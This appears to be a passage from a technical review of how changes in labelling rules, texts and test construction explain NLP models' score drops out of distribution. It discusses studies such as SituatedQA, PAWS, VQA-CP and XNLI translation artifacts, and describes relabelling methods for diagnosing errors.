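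Datasets that use the same word can define it differently. *Define Your Terms* (2024) compares definitions from several datasets. One excludes blasphemy, historical denial and incitement to terrorism from hate speech. Another has a category for content that glorifies or supports hateful actions, events and organisations. A post that urges people to support a terrorist group could therefore count as hateful in the second dataset but not in the first. A third dataset counts a post as offensive if anyone at all could take offence.

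The instructions for harmless swearing conflict too. Davidson and colleagues told crowd workers to judge the whole tweet and its context rather than any particular word, however offensive. Under the definitions in *AfriHate* (2025), a tweet can be neutral only if it contains no bad language. One of Sap and colleagues' posts, a complaint about painful mosquito bites, attacks nobody but includes a swear word, so it would not be neutral under the *AfriHate* definition.

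Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) studied these differences empirically in hate speech datasets in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) cites their conclusion that conflicting labels are a major obstacle to merging such datasets, and adds that differing guidelines contribute to this. Its researchers handled conflicts between exact duplicates when they filtered their data, but note that similar texts with different labels are harder to find. They also suggest that different guidelines can lower a model's score on datasets it was not trained on.

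The problem persists in newer datasets. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) found that many publications on hate speech do not define it, and that the definitions in those that do vary significantly in scope. Most researchers had created their labels from scratch, so a set of labels is typically used in only one dataset.

Some developers merge datasets even though their definitions differ. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection* (2026) combines sixteen datasets in four languages under the labels "hate" and "neutral". Three of them had separate classes for hateful and offensive texts, and the paper counts both as hate, which it acknowledges is a simplification. A model trained on the merged data learns a mixture of labelling rules. If its score differs between test sets, part of the difference may reflect how closely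 each dataset's definition matches that mixture.

Differences in definition are well documented, but there are fewer measurements of the case Michel describes, where a reclaimed slur is acceptable from some speakers and abusive from others. Sap and colleagues left out posts that were both anti-Black in content and written in African American English, because in-group use, sarcasm and reclaimed slurs make their toxicity hard to judge. Michel's example is a convincing account of how the rule can change, but it does not show how often this happens.

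### Questions whose answers change

For some questions, the right answer depends on when or where someone asks. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) studies such questions, taken from existing English datasets. The answer to "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" was 9 in September 2017 and 10 in September 2019. The question has the same wording at both dates, so the change cannot come from new vocabulary and is conditional shift in its strict sense.

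Crowd workers judged whether the answers to about 9,000 questions changed over time. They said yes for 11% to 42% of the questions, depending on the source of the questions. The share was highest for questions whose answers are in tables, and Zhang and Choi deliberately included many of these. They estimate that about 16.5% of answers depend on context in NQ-Open, a widely used set of questions that people typed into a search engine.

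This figure limits how much a change of date can explain. Even if all of those answers had changed, a system that remembered every old answer would still be right about 83.5% of the time, because the rule stays the same for the remaining questions.

Zhang and Choi tested how changed facts affect two existing question-answering systems trained on Natural Questions, a dataset from 2018. One system looked up passages in Wikipedia, and the other relied on what it had learned in training. The researchers compared the systems' performance on questions whose answers had stayed the same since 2018 with their performance on questions whose answers had changed by February 2021.

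| System | Latest information available | Correct on 267 stable questions | Correct on 209 updated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With retrieval | December 2018 | 27.3% | 7.2% |
| With retrieval | February 2021 | 26.6% | 11.5% |
| With retrieval, further trained on newer answers | February 2021 | 28.1% | 17.2% |
| Without retrieval | February 2019 | 28.8% | 5.3% |
| Without retrieval, further trained on newer answers | February 2019, plus the newer answers | 28.1% | 6.7% |

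These systems are old, but comparing them still helps separate failures caused by missing information from failures of the system itself. The system without retrieval had no information from after February 2019, so most of its failures on updated questions are expected. For the system with the 2021 version of Wikipedia, at least one of the 50 retrieved passages contained the right answer for 60% of the updated questions, but the system gave that answer for only 11.5%. For stable questions, the figures were 78% and 27%. It therefore used the available answer less often when the answer had changed. Those failures are faults of the system, although the updated questions may also have been harder in other ways.

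Zhang and Choi tested the effect of location by removing it from questions that had originally included it. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1996 for Nigeria and 1959 for the United States. Without a location, the retrieval system answered 6.1% of such questions correctly. It scored 23.8% when the intended country was the United States and 2.9% for rarely mentioned places, so in effect it defaulted to the United States. Adding the location back raised the overall score to 25.0%, which removed only about a fifth of the original failures. Adding a date to time-dependent questions gave no such improvement.

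The questions about place are good evidence that the right answer depends on the omitted location, but not that people often omit it. Zhang and Choi had to create these questions because annotators of the original datasets had often rejected such questions as ambiguous.

Zhang and Choi's data also show why a comparison of labels needs a baseline. They collected new answers to questions from Natural Questions and compared them with the originals, using only answers valid for 2018. About 40% matched exactly, but annotators in the original project had agreed with one another only 49% of the time, so most of the mismatches would probably have occurred even with the same annotators. In 70% of the 50 mismatches that Zhang and Choi examined, the question had several acceptable answers or the annotators had written the same answer in different forms, such as "Wilt Chamberlain" and "Chamberlain, Wilt".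 Counting every mismatch as a change in the labelling rule would therefore have suggested a large conditional shift when there was hardly any.

A model can also give a right answer when its information is outdated. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that language models often give a correct answer with the wrong date. One model correctly answered that a Korean dance was on a UNESCO heritage list, but gave the wrong inscription date. Such a model can do well while the facts are stable, even if it can't correctly identify the period for which they hold.

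### Classifiers that age

Zhang and Choi kept the questions fixed and changed the date, but in ordinary use the texts change too. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) measured the combined effect on eight tasks. For each task, they trained GPT-2, an early large language model, on labelled data from one period and tested it on data from others. They kept the amount of training data constant and reported the average number of points lost for each year between the training and test data. The table shows the results for six of the tasks.

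| Task | What the label records | Points lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a US politician's party from a tweet | Fact about the author | 7.72 |
| Identify which of three news outlets published an article | Fact about the article's origin | 5.46 |
| Summarise a news article | A reference summary | 1.38 |
| Identify how an article frames an issue | Annotator's judgement | 0.98 |
| Identify the type of a name in a tweet | Annotator's judgement | 0.96 |
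| Predict the star rating of a Yelp review | The author's rating | 0.26 |

The party classifiers aged fastest. The next table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the two parties.

| Training data | Tested on 2015 tweets | Tested on 2020 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled tweets from 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| The same, after further pre-training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 | 90.9 | 50.8 |
| Labelled tweets from 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

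Label shift explains very little of the fall, even though Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015 and the reverse was true by 2020. A classifier that recognises 95% of Republican tweets and 88% of Democratic ones has an F1 score of about 92 if two thirds of the tweets are Republican, and about 90 if two thirds are Democratic and nothing else has changed. Label shift would therefore have lowered the score by about two points, but the actual fall was 43.

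The tweets within each party must have changed as well, so this was not label shift, even though a politician's party comes before the tweet. One remaining explanation is that the same words came to indicate a different party. For example, praise for "the president" probably came mostly from Democrats in 2015 and mostly from Republicans in 2020. That would be a change in the labelling rule, although no politician's own label changed, because Luu and colleagues excluded anyone who switched parties. The other explanation is that the tweets of 2020 were about subjects absent in 2015, so the older data could not have taught the classifier which party discussed them.

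Further pre-training on unlabelled tweets from 2020 exposed the model to new words and subjects but raised its score by only 2.4 points, while labelled tweets from the same year raised it by almost 30. Unfamiliar vocabulary alone is therefore an unlikely explanation. This does not prove that the rule changed, because the model could not learn from unlabelled tweets which party a new subject is associated with. Luu and colleagues think changes in the task are hard to separate from changes in the language, and they did not try to separate them.

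Scientific abstracts gave a different result. Classifiers that identified the type of a scientific term scored 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016 when trained on labelled data from before 2000, and 72.5 when trained on labelled data from the test period. Further pre-training on unlabelled scientific articles raised the score of the classifier with older labels to 66.4 with articles from before 2000 and to 66.8 with recent ones. Much of its weakness therefore came from too little pre-training on scientific writing of any date, which is little evidence that the rule changed. When both classifiers were further pre-trained on recent articles, the one with recent labels still scored about nine points higher.

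In the table of six tasks, classifiers aged faster when the label recorded a fact outside the text, such as the author's party, than when annotators judged the text itself. This pattern fits the omitted-variable account, since the link between a text and a fact about its author can change while readers' understanding stays the same. But there are only six tasks, and the classifiers for Yelp ratings, which also come from the author, aged least. Data from a project that labels old and new texts together also cannot show how annotators' standards change over time. Luu and colleagues suggest that judgements about controversy and social norms may change, but they did not test this.

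### How common changes in the rule are

These studies cannot show what share of language tasks violate the covariate-shift assumption, because the researchers mostly looked where they expected to find differences. Sap and colleagues chose posts that people were likely to judge differently, and Zhang and Choi searched for questions whose answers change. Luu and colleagues covered a wider range and included Yelp as a possible contrast, but their eight tasks were not a random sample.

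Yelp is the best evidence that people's use of labels can stay stable. A classifier's score fell by only about one point over five years. If reviewers had begun to use the stars very differently, a classifier trained on older reviews should have lost much more, unless two changes cancelled out. Covariate shift is a reasonable approximation here, and the texts changed little too. MNLI is also fairly stable when the writers change. In the relabelling study, agreement was higher on sentiment and stance than on hate speech, although values around 0.7 still leave considerable disagreement.

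Poor transfer between datasets is weak evidence that the labelling rule changed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports that people scored 80.1% and the best model 74.6% on GLUE-X, a set of cross-domain classification tests. People therefore disagreed with about a fifth of the labels. A changed rule could explain some of that disagreement, but so could ambiguous texts, mistaken labels and careless readers.

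How common violations are also depends on how large a difference has to be to count as one. If the source and target labelling rules have to agree on every text, almost any change of annotators or dates will violate the assumption. To judge a model, we have to compare the amount of disagreement between the rules with the drop in the model's score. For a model that follows the source rule, disagreement on 1% of the target texts can explain only one point of a 20-point drop, while disagreement on 15% can explain most of it.

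By that standard, the claim that covariate shift is often violated is well supported for abuse detection, where definitions and annotators both differ, and for questions about current facts. For textual inference, there is good evidence that readers disagree, but much less evidence that the labelling rule differs between datasets. For language tasks in general, we can't estimate how often violations occur from a collection of selected cases.

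## Evidence from test sets that were built or altered on purpose

Researchers often make an out-of-distribution test by editing, selecting or translating existing examples. These changes can make the labels stop matching the source rule, even if the readers, guidelines and date are the same.

Li and colleagues group out-of-distribution tests into three lines of research. Work on domain generalisation tests models on text from other genres or groups of writers. Work on dataset biases uses examples on which a suspected shortcut fails, as HANS does. Work on adversarial robustness makes small edits to a text to see whether the model's answer changes. They treat all three as studies of covariate shift, but warn that some ways of making the test data may change p(y|x) or p(y), which they want to keep fixed.

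### Which of the two conditions matters

Covariate shift usually means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays fixed, so p(y) can change too. If p(y|x) changes, a model that learned the source rule is expected to fail. If p(y) changes only because some kinds of text have become more common, a model that learned the rule perfectly still gives the best answer to every text. Its precision may fall, but any wrong answers a model gives under this kind of shift still count as its own errors.

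Li and colleagues also give a formula for p(x|y), which they write as p(y|x)p(x). That product is the joint probability p(x, y). Bayes' rule divides it by p(y):

p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y).

In the earlier example of short and long reviews, the product for short positive reviews is 80% × 50% = 40%, their share of all reviews. Dividing by the 60% of reviews that are positive gives 67%, the share of positive reviews that are short. Omitting this division does not affect a comparison of source and target if p(y) is the same in both, because the missing factor cancels. The comparison is wrong when p(y) changes, which is one of the cases they warn about.

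### Edited text

In an adversarial test, a program changes a few words or characters, and the evaluators keep the label of the original text. They count an error if the model's answer changes. This assumes that the edit did not change the correct label. If it did, a model that classifies the new text correctly will be counted as wrong.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, checked two programs that replace words with supposed synonyms. In one case, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative. This counted as a failure, though many readers would agree that the new phrase is negative.

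They asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether the edits preserved the original meaning, and proposed an average of 4 ("agree") as the minimum. Edits from the two programs averaged 3.28 and 2.70. The researchers then tightened the limits on how far the first program could depart from the original and added a grammar checker. The table shows the results for BERT on three sets of reviews, where "success" means that the program found an edit that changed a correct answer.

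| Reviews | Meaning preserved, original limits | Meaning preserved, stricter limits | Success, original limits | Success, stricter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Movie Review | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Stricter limits also rule out some edits that keep the meaning, so part of the fall of 71 to 88 points comes from a narrower search. The fall therefore does not measure the share of the original edits that changed the label.

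The ratings also measure meaning, which is not the same as the label. Morris and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a passage is in Modern or Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. In sentiment classification, by contrast, changing an actor's name alters a review's meaning but not whether it is favourable.

This distinction may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced the program that later averaged 2.70, reported that people still classified its edited texts correctly. Readers could well recognise an edited review as negative but deny that it means the same as the original. But *Elephant in the Room* (2020) assessed several methods with automatic measures and human judgements, and found that most produced text that was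 often unnatural and did not properly preserve the original label.

Even a small share of changed labels can distort the results, because the evaluators look only at cases where the model's answer changed. Suppose a program edits 1,000 reviews and reverses the correct label of 50. A weak model gets all 50 right by their new labels but makes mistakes on 200 of the others. The evaluators record 250 failures, of which 20% are spurious. A better model also gets the 50 right but makes only 20 mistakes on the others, so the evaluators record 70 failures, of which 71% are spurious. Because the spurious share rises as models improve, an audit should sample from the recorded failures as well as from all the edits.

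The edits can also make the wording unnatural. A grammar checker found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of the first program's examples and 32% of the second's. Some were mistakes that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". The source may contain almost no such text, so a model can fail on it because of a support mismatch even if the label is still right.

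For edits made under the original limits, a model's error cannot be interpreted until someone relabels the edited text. The error is informative if readers keep the old label, but expected if they change it.

A more recent study has better evidence that the labels stayed correct. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, used a language model to reword the second sentence of inference pairs. They tested six older models trained on MNLI, each only on pairs it had labelled correctly. Two annotators judged 99% of 100 sampled rewordings equivalent to the originals. Yet at least one of five rewordings changed the model's answer for 12.9% of the MNLI pairs on average, and for 23.7% of the pairs from other datasets.

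If 1% of all rewordings were faulty, at most 5% of pairs would have a faulty one among their five, which is too few to explain the whole 12.9%. But with a sample of only 100, the true share of faulty rewordings could be several percent.

The design also provides a check that needs no human labels. Arakelyan and colleagues kept a rewording only if the model under test predicted that it and the original entailed each other. If the model then predicted that the first sentence entailed one version but not the other, its predictions contradicted each other, and at least one was wrong whether or not the annotators were right.

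### Pairs with the same words

Editing can also produce examples whose labels people then check. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) did this for paraphrase identification, the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. It used Quora Question Pairs, a collection of about 400,000 pairs of questions. Only about 1,000 pairs have exactly the same words in both questions, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so a model can learn to answer "paraphrase" whenever the words match. Only about 200 pairs, or 0.05% of the collection, contradict this shortcut.

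Zhang and colleagues swapped words to create pairs such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". Five people labelled each pair, and the researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. The resulting Quora set has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases, and the researchers kept 677 for testing. They made a second set from Wikipedia, where they also translated sentences into German and back to obtain more paraphrases. In that set, 44.2% of the pairs are paraphrases.

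Li and colleagues use PAWS as their example of a test that may change p(y). The overall share of paraphrases matters less here than the share among pairs with the same words:

p(paraphrase | same words) = 80% in the source, 31.3% in the target.

The labelling rule has changed for a model that receives the words without their order. Its best answer for these pairs in the source is "paraphrase", which is right 80% of the time there but only 31.3% of the time on the PAWS pairs from Quora. The rule appears to be the same for a model that receives the full sentences, because a reader of either dataset would treat a flight from New York to Florida and a flight from Florida to New York as different. This is an assumption, since different people labelled the two datasets, but the raters agreed 92% of the time before filtering, which suggests that most answers were clear.

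Zhang and colleagues trained six models on the Quora pairs, then trained them again with about 12,000 PAWS pairs added. The table compares the accuracy of four of them with that of always giving the same answer. This baseline score is an estimate that assumes the 677 test pairs contain about the same share of paraphrases as the whole set.

| Model | Quora test | PAWS, trained on Quora only | PAWS, trained on both |
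|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (ignores most word order) | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| DecAtt (matches words across sentences) | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
| DIIN (compares words in context) | 89.2% | 32.8% | 83.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |
| Always "not a paraphrase" | | About 69% | About 69% |

After training on Quora alone, every model in the table scored about as well on PAWS as it would by always answering "paraphrase" (about 31%). *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar result for BERT, which scored 91.3% on Quora and 32.2% on PAWS.

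The bag-of-words model's errors are expected, because it cannot represent word order. They reflect a limit of its design, since the word order was in the text and more examples hardly helped. BERT's errors are informative, because it received the word order and did not use it. They show that the trained model was unreliable on such pairs, but not that its design could not handle them. With PAWS pairs in the training data, its accuracy on PAWS rose by 51.5 points, and its accuracy on Quora stayed at 90.5%. DIIN, with fewer than 1% of BERT's parameters, improved almost as much. Training on the Quora data alone had done very little to favor word order over the shortcut in either model.

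DecAtt's improvement is harder to interpret. Its accuracy doubled, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would have scored about the same. A model can gain 34 points on this test largely by learning that pairs with the same words are now usually not paraphrases. DecAtt also got better at ranking the pairs, so it learned something more than that, but accuracy alone would not have shown it.

### Answers in inverted proportions

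*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that many researchers had used such a change in proportions, some unintentionally. The paper examined VQA-CP, a test of visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. Models trained on an earlier dataset, VQA v2, could often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, most questions that begin "Is there a" have the answer "yes".

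VQA-CP redistributes the VQA examples between training and test data. The questions are sorted into 65 types by their opening words, the examples are grouped by type and answer, and each group is assigned to either training or test. As a result, answers that are common for a question type in training tend to be rare in the test data, and vice versa.

The annotators' answers are unchanged, but the creators selected examples by answer, so the result is close to label shift within each question type. If the answer is clear from the image, the rule for labelling an image and question stays the same. If the image is unclear, the best guess depends on how common each answer is, which has changed.

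A model can exploit the inversion without using the image. Suppose 80% of the answers to one type of question are "yes" in training and 20% are "yes" in the test. A model that guesses at random with the training frequencies, answering "yes" 80% of the time, gets 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the test questions right. If it inverts those frequencies and answers "yes" 20% of the time, its accuracy rises to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68%.

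Teney and colleagues tried this on the real data and held out 8,000 training examples to measure in-distribution accuracy. In each cell of the table, the first figure is accuracy on those examples and the second is accuracy on the VQA-CP test.

| Method | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard trained model | 79.5% → 43.0% | 49.6% → 12.2% | 55.7% → 44.0% |
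| Same model, barred from giving its top answer | 44.1% → 82.4% | 25.0% → 27.6% | 20.9% → 22.3% |
| Random guesses, training frequencies | 70.1% → 25.9% | 32.8% → 9.3% | 10.6% → 2.6% |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 55.4% → 83.3% | 11.1% → 49.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The best published methods in their comparison scored 72.8% on yes/no questions and 31.1% on number questions, so random guesses with inverted frequencies beat them on both. A high score on those questions therefore does not show that a method has learned to use the image.

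A developer who knows the new proportions can legitimately adjust for them, as with the toxicity filter, but VQA-CP was supposed to simulate a target that the developer does not know. Most of the methods that Teney and colleagues reviewed relied on how the test had been built. Because there was no official validation set, almost all the methods also used the test set to choose between versions of a model. Choosing this way can favour inversion even if nobody designs for it.

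The usual check on ordinary data did not reveal the problem because researchers retrained each method on VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common for a given question, leaving little imbalance to invert. Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model on both held-out training data and the VQA-CP test set, and concentrating on the "other" questions, which are hard to guess.

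The standard model's drop on yes/no questions shows that it relied on answer frequencies. A particular error counts against the model only if the image was enough to determine the answer. Otherwise, following the training frequencies was the best strategy available, and the error is expected.

### Translated tests

Translating a test set is usually meant to change only its language. XNLI, a widely used test of textual inference, consists of sentence pairs that people wrote and labelled in English and that professionals translated into 14 other languages, keeping the English labels. Researchers train a multilingual model on English pairs and commonly interpret its lower score in another language as a failure to transfer what it learned.

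Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) identified another cause in *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*. The translators worked on the two sentences of each pair separately, so they could translate the same English word in two different ways. This reduces the number of words the two sentences share, which inference models use as a sign of entailment. One third of the pairs in every language are entailments. XLM-R, a multilingual model trained on English, predicted entailment for 32.4% of the English pairs but only 27.0% of the translated ones.

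To separate the effect of translation from that of language, Artetxe and colleagues had native speakers write 2,490 new pairs in Spanish and professionals translate them into English. XLM-R, still trained on English, scored 81.0% on the Spanish originals and 77.5% on the English translations. Because it did worse in the language of its training data, a failure to transfer between languages cannot explain the difference.

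They also retrained the model on English pairs that had been machine-translated into Spanish and back into English. On XNLI, this reduced the apparent gap between English and the other languages by about a quarter, from an average of 10.0 points to 7.6. On the Spanish originals, the retrained model did not clearly improve.

Training on translated text improved some results and worsened others. Artetxe and colleagues trained RoBERTa, an English model, on English text translated into Finnish and back. Its accuracy on English examples with distracting word overlap rose from 64.9% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on examples that depend on antonyms fell from 72.9% to 56.6%. They also note that the strong link between word overlap and entailment, which translation weakens, may be a flaw in the original English data.

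If the translated pairs keep their correct labels, the model's errors partly show how it uses word overlap rather than how well it knows the other language. Artetxe and colleagues recommend writing the examples in each language, translating from another language into English as well, or translating whole documents so that the wording stays consistent. The effect was smaller in two question-answering tests whose translators saw the question together with its context.

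Translation can also change the correct label, and several audits have tried to measure how often. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), two bilingual annotators checked 50 translated examples in each of four languages and found that the original label no longer applied to 2–4% of them. For *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak-speaking annotator relabelled 100 translated inference pairs and disagreed with 11 of the original labels. A second annotator attributed six of the disagreements to mistakes by the first annotator, three to errors in the English dataset and two to translation.

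When annotators disagree with the labels on a translated test set, relabelling the English originals shows how much disagreement to expect without translation. Annotators for *Myanmar XNLI* (2025) matched the original labels on 71.25% of English examples and 63.25% of their Burmese translations. Agreement was only 8 points lower in Burmese, and some of that difference may be chance, so the disagreement on more than a third of the Burmese examples should not all be attributed to translation.

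Using a model in place of bilingual annotators leaves more doubt about whether translation preserved the labels. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026), a language model judging whether prompts were harmful gave 92.6% of translations the same label as their English originals. But it agreed with the dataset's own labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts. Human labels would be needed to separate the judge's errors from the translator's, so the paper treats the result as a rough indication.

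If translation invalidates 2–4% of the labels, a model that follows the source rule perfectly will lose about that many points. Invalid labels alone can't explain a drop of 10 points, but they could explain a difference of two or three points between languages, so the cause of such a difference is unknown until bilingual readers have checked the labels.

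## Finding out which change caused a drop in score

A developer can use relabelling with any out-of-distribution test, not only translations, by having people label a sample of the target texts as the source annotators would have. This gives the model two scores on the same texts, one under each labelling rule, so the texts cannot explain the difference between the scores.

### Relabelling the target texts

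Suppose a toxicity filter trained on comments from a newspaper's site scores 92% on other comments from that site, but 78% on player chat that a games company labelled under its own guidelines. The developer then asks annotators who have learned the newspaper's guidelines to label 500 chat messages, and the filter scores 87% against their labels.

| Texts | Guidelines behind the labels | Accuracy | Change |
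|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper comments | Newspaper's | 92% | |
| Player chat | Newspaper's | 87% | −5 points |
| Player chat | Games company's | 78% | −9 points |

Five points of the 14-point drop come from the change in the texts and nine from the change in the rule. With 500 messages, the standard error is about 1.5 points for the 87% score and 1.7 points for the nine-point difference, so a much smaller sample would be of little use.

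The nine-point difference is a net figure. If the two sets of labels disagree on 15% of the messages, the scores of 87% and 78% imply the following breakdown.

| | Filter gives the newspaper-style label | Filter gives the other label |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of labels agree | 75% | 10% |
| The labels differ | 12% | 3% |

On 12% of the messages, the filter correctly applied the newspaper's guidelines, which it was trained on, but the company's label was different. These failures are expected. On 3%, the filter broke the newspaper's guidelines and happened to match the company's label. Another 10% are wrong under both sets of guidelines, and only these can count against the filter.

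The result depends on which texts the developer relabels. The developer could instead have relabelled newspaper comments under the company's guidelines. If the two rules disagree on only 1% of those comments, the change of rule would seem to explain at most one point of the drop, and the change of texts at least 13. Both calculations are correct, but relabelling the player chat is the better way to judge the errors, because they occurred there.

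Annotators also disagree when they follow the same guidelines, which can look like a change of rule. Let ε be the probability that an annotator departs by chance from the label that the guidelines require. With two classes, a filter with true accuracy a has

measured accuracy = a(1 − ε) + (1 − a)ε,

because a wrong answer counts as right when the annotator makes the same mistake. Two annotators working independently disagree with probability 2ε(1 − ε), so the developer can estimate ε by having two people label each message.

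Suppose pairs of annotators disagree on about 4% of the chat messages under the newspaper's guidelines and on about 15% under the company's. Then ε is 2% for the newspaper's annotators and 8% for the company's, and solving for a gives true accuracies of 88.5% and 83.3%. If the company's annotators had been as consistent as the newspaper's, the filter would have scored 82% against their labels. The change of rule therefore explains five of the nine points, and noisier labels explain the other four.

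This correction assumes that slips are equally likely on every message. In practice, people tend to disagree about the same ambiguous messages, so it is safer to collect several labels per message under each set of guidelines and compare the majority labels.

The new annotators may also interpret the newspaper's guidelines differently from the staff who labelled the training data. To check this, the developer can have the new annotators relabel some newspaper comments. If the filter's score on those comments falls from 92% to 90% with the new labels, two of the five points attributed to the texts probably come from the annotators.

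Relabelling works best if the source guidelines cover the target texts. A newspaper's guidelines may not mention taunts that are normal in a game, so annotators would have to improvise. Chen and Xia showed that a source distribution does not determine a labelling rule for texts it cannot produce. Written guidelines can extend the rule to new texts, but only to those their wording covers.

### Comparing models with people

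The five points of the drop associated with the texts could come from a weakness in the filter or from messages that nobody can label reliably. If people label the same texts accurately, the second explanation is less likely.

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020), Miller, Krauth and colleagues made this comparison for SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage. They built four new test sets, one each from Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They copied the original instructions, interface, worker qualifications and pay so that only the passages would differ.

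The table gives the average drop in F1 score from the original SQuAD test across the more than 100 models tested. F1 here measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer.

| New test set | Questions | Drop for models | Drop for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 10,065 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 3.0 |

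The people who took the tests were the graduate students and postdocs among the researchers. Each first answered 500 practice questions from SQuAD's training data and checked their answers against the reference answers. The group then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set.

On the original test, people and the best model, XLNet, both scored 95.1. On the Amazon questions, people scored 92.1 and XLNet scored 81.7. Miller and colleagues conclude that a rise in the lowest attainable error cannot explain the whole drop. People fell only 7.9 points short of a perfect 100 on the Amazon questions, so at least 10 of the 18 points that XLNet missed were avoidable in principle.

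The human scores are also evidence about the labelling rule. The researchers had learned SQuAD's conventions, such as how much detail to include in an answer, from the practice questions. If the crowd workers had followed different conventions for Amazon reviews, the researchers' scores should have fallen sharply. They fell by three points, and by nearly as much on the new Wikipedia questions. The change from Wikipedia to Amazon therefore looks close to covariate shift, with few expected failures.

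However, people know things that the training data do not contain. Miller and colleagues examined 192 questions from each set and found that 18.8% of the Amazon questions and 20.3% of the Reddit questions required world knowledge to connect the wording of the question to the passage, compared with 8.3% of the SQuAD questions. Anyone who has used a kitchen has some of the knowledge that the Amazon questions require, but a model trained on encyclopedia articles may not.

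Miller and colleagues tested whether a change in the mix of reasoning types explained the drops in score. They calculated a model's score on each type and reweighted the scores to match the new mix, which explained almost none of the change. But this method assumes that questions of the same type are equally hard for a model whatever their topic, so that a world-knowledge question about saucepans is as hard as one about history.

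Human success therefore shows that people can find the answers, but it doesn't show that a model could have learned to find them from SQuAD. Some evidence suggests that the training data partly caused the drop. The best model trained on six question-answering datasets did better on the Reddit and Amazon questions than any model trained on SQuAD alone, though many others trained on the six datasets showed little or no benefit. All these models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores are not evidence about current systems.

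The result of a human comparison depends on who takes part. On HANS, crowd workers did much worse than linguists, so comparing the models only with crowd workers would have made the models' errors look more excusable than they were. People and models should also receive the same input, since a reader who can see the product page has an unfair advantage on reviews like "it doesn't run", whose meaning depends on the product.

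### Training on a little target data

Further training can show whether a model can learn the cases it got wrong. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) start with a model that does well on its original test set and badly on a challenge set. They train it further on a small number of challenge examples, then retest it on the original test set and on challenge examples it has not seen. They describe three main outcomes.

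| Original test | Challenge set | What they infer |
|---|---|---|
| Score holds | Score recovers | The original training data lacked such cases |
| Score holds | Score stays low | The model's design has a weakness |
| Score falls | Score may or may not recover | The two datasets conflict in some way |

"Inoculation by Fine-Tuning" took two small inference models trained on MNLI and trained them further on examples from challenge sets. One challenge set adds the words "and true is true" to the second sentence of each pair. After training on only 100 such pairs, one of the models regained over 90% of the accuracy it had lost, with no harm to its MNLI score. On misspelled sentences, neither model recovered much, even when one of them had access to individual letters.

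A set of pairs about numbers produced the third outcome. One model recovered fully with the same 100 examples, but its MNLI accuracy fell substantially. A model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 examples, but Liu, Schwartz and Smith found that three crude rules label 82% of the set correctly. One is to answer "neutral" whenever the second sentence contains "more than" or "less than". The model had probably learned patterns like these, which are specific to the test.

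Even the first outcome is ambiguous, because the new examples may have taught the model a different labelling convention. For example, on the site whose new guidelines count mild insults as toxic, the filter starts flagging mild insults after training on 100 newly labelled comments, and its target score recovers. If mild insults make up 1% of the source comments, its source score falls by only one point. This looks like the first outcome, although nothing was missing from the source data.

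A relabelled sample can distinguish between the two explanations. The table continues the newspaper and games company example, with invented scores for the filter after further training.

| | Accuracy on chat, newspaper-style labels | Accuracy on chat, company's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 87% | 78% |
| After, if it learned cases that the source lacked | 91% | 80% |
| After, if it learned the company's convention | 79% | 90% |

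Since the two sets of labels differ on 15% of the messages, a filter that followed the newspaper's rule perfectly would score 85% against the company's labels. A higher score shows that the filter has learned at least part of the company's rule.

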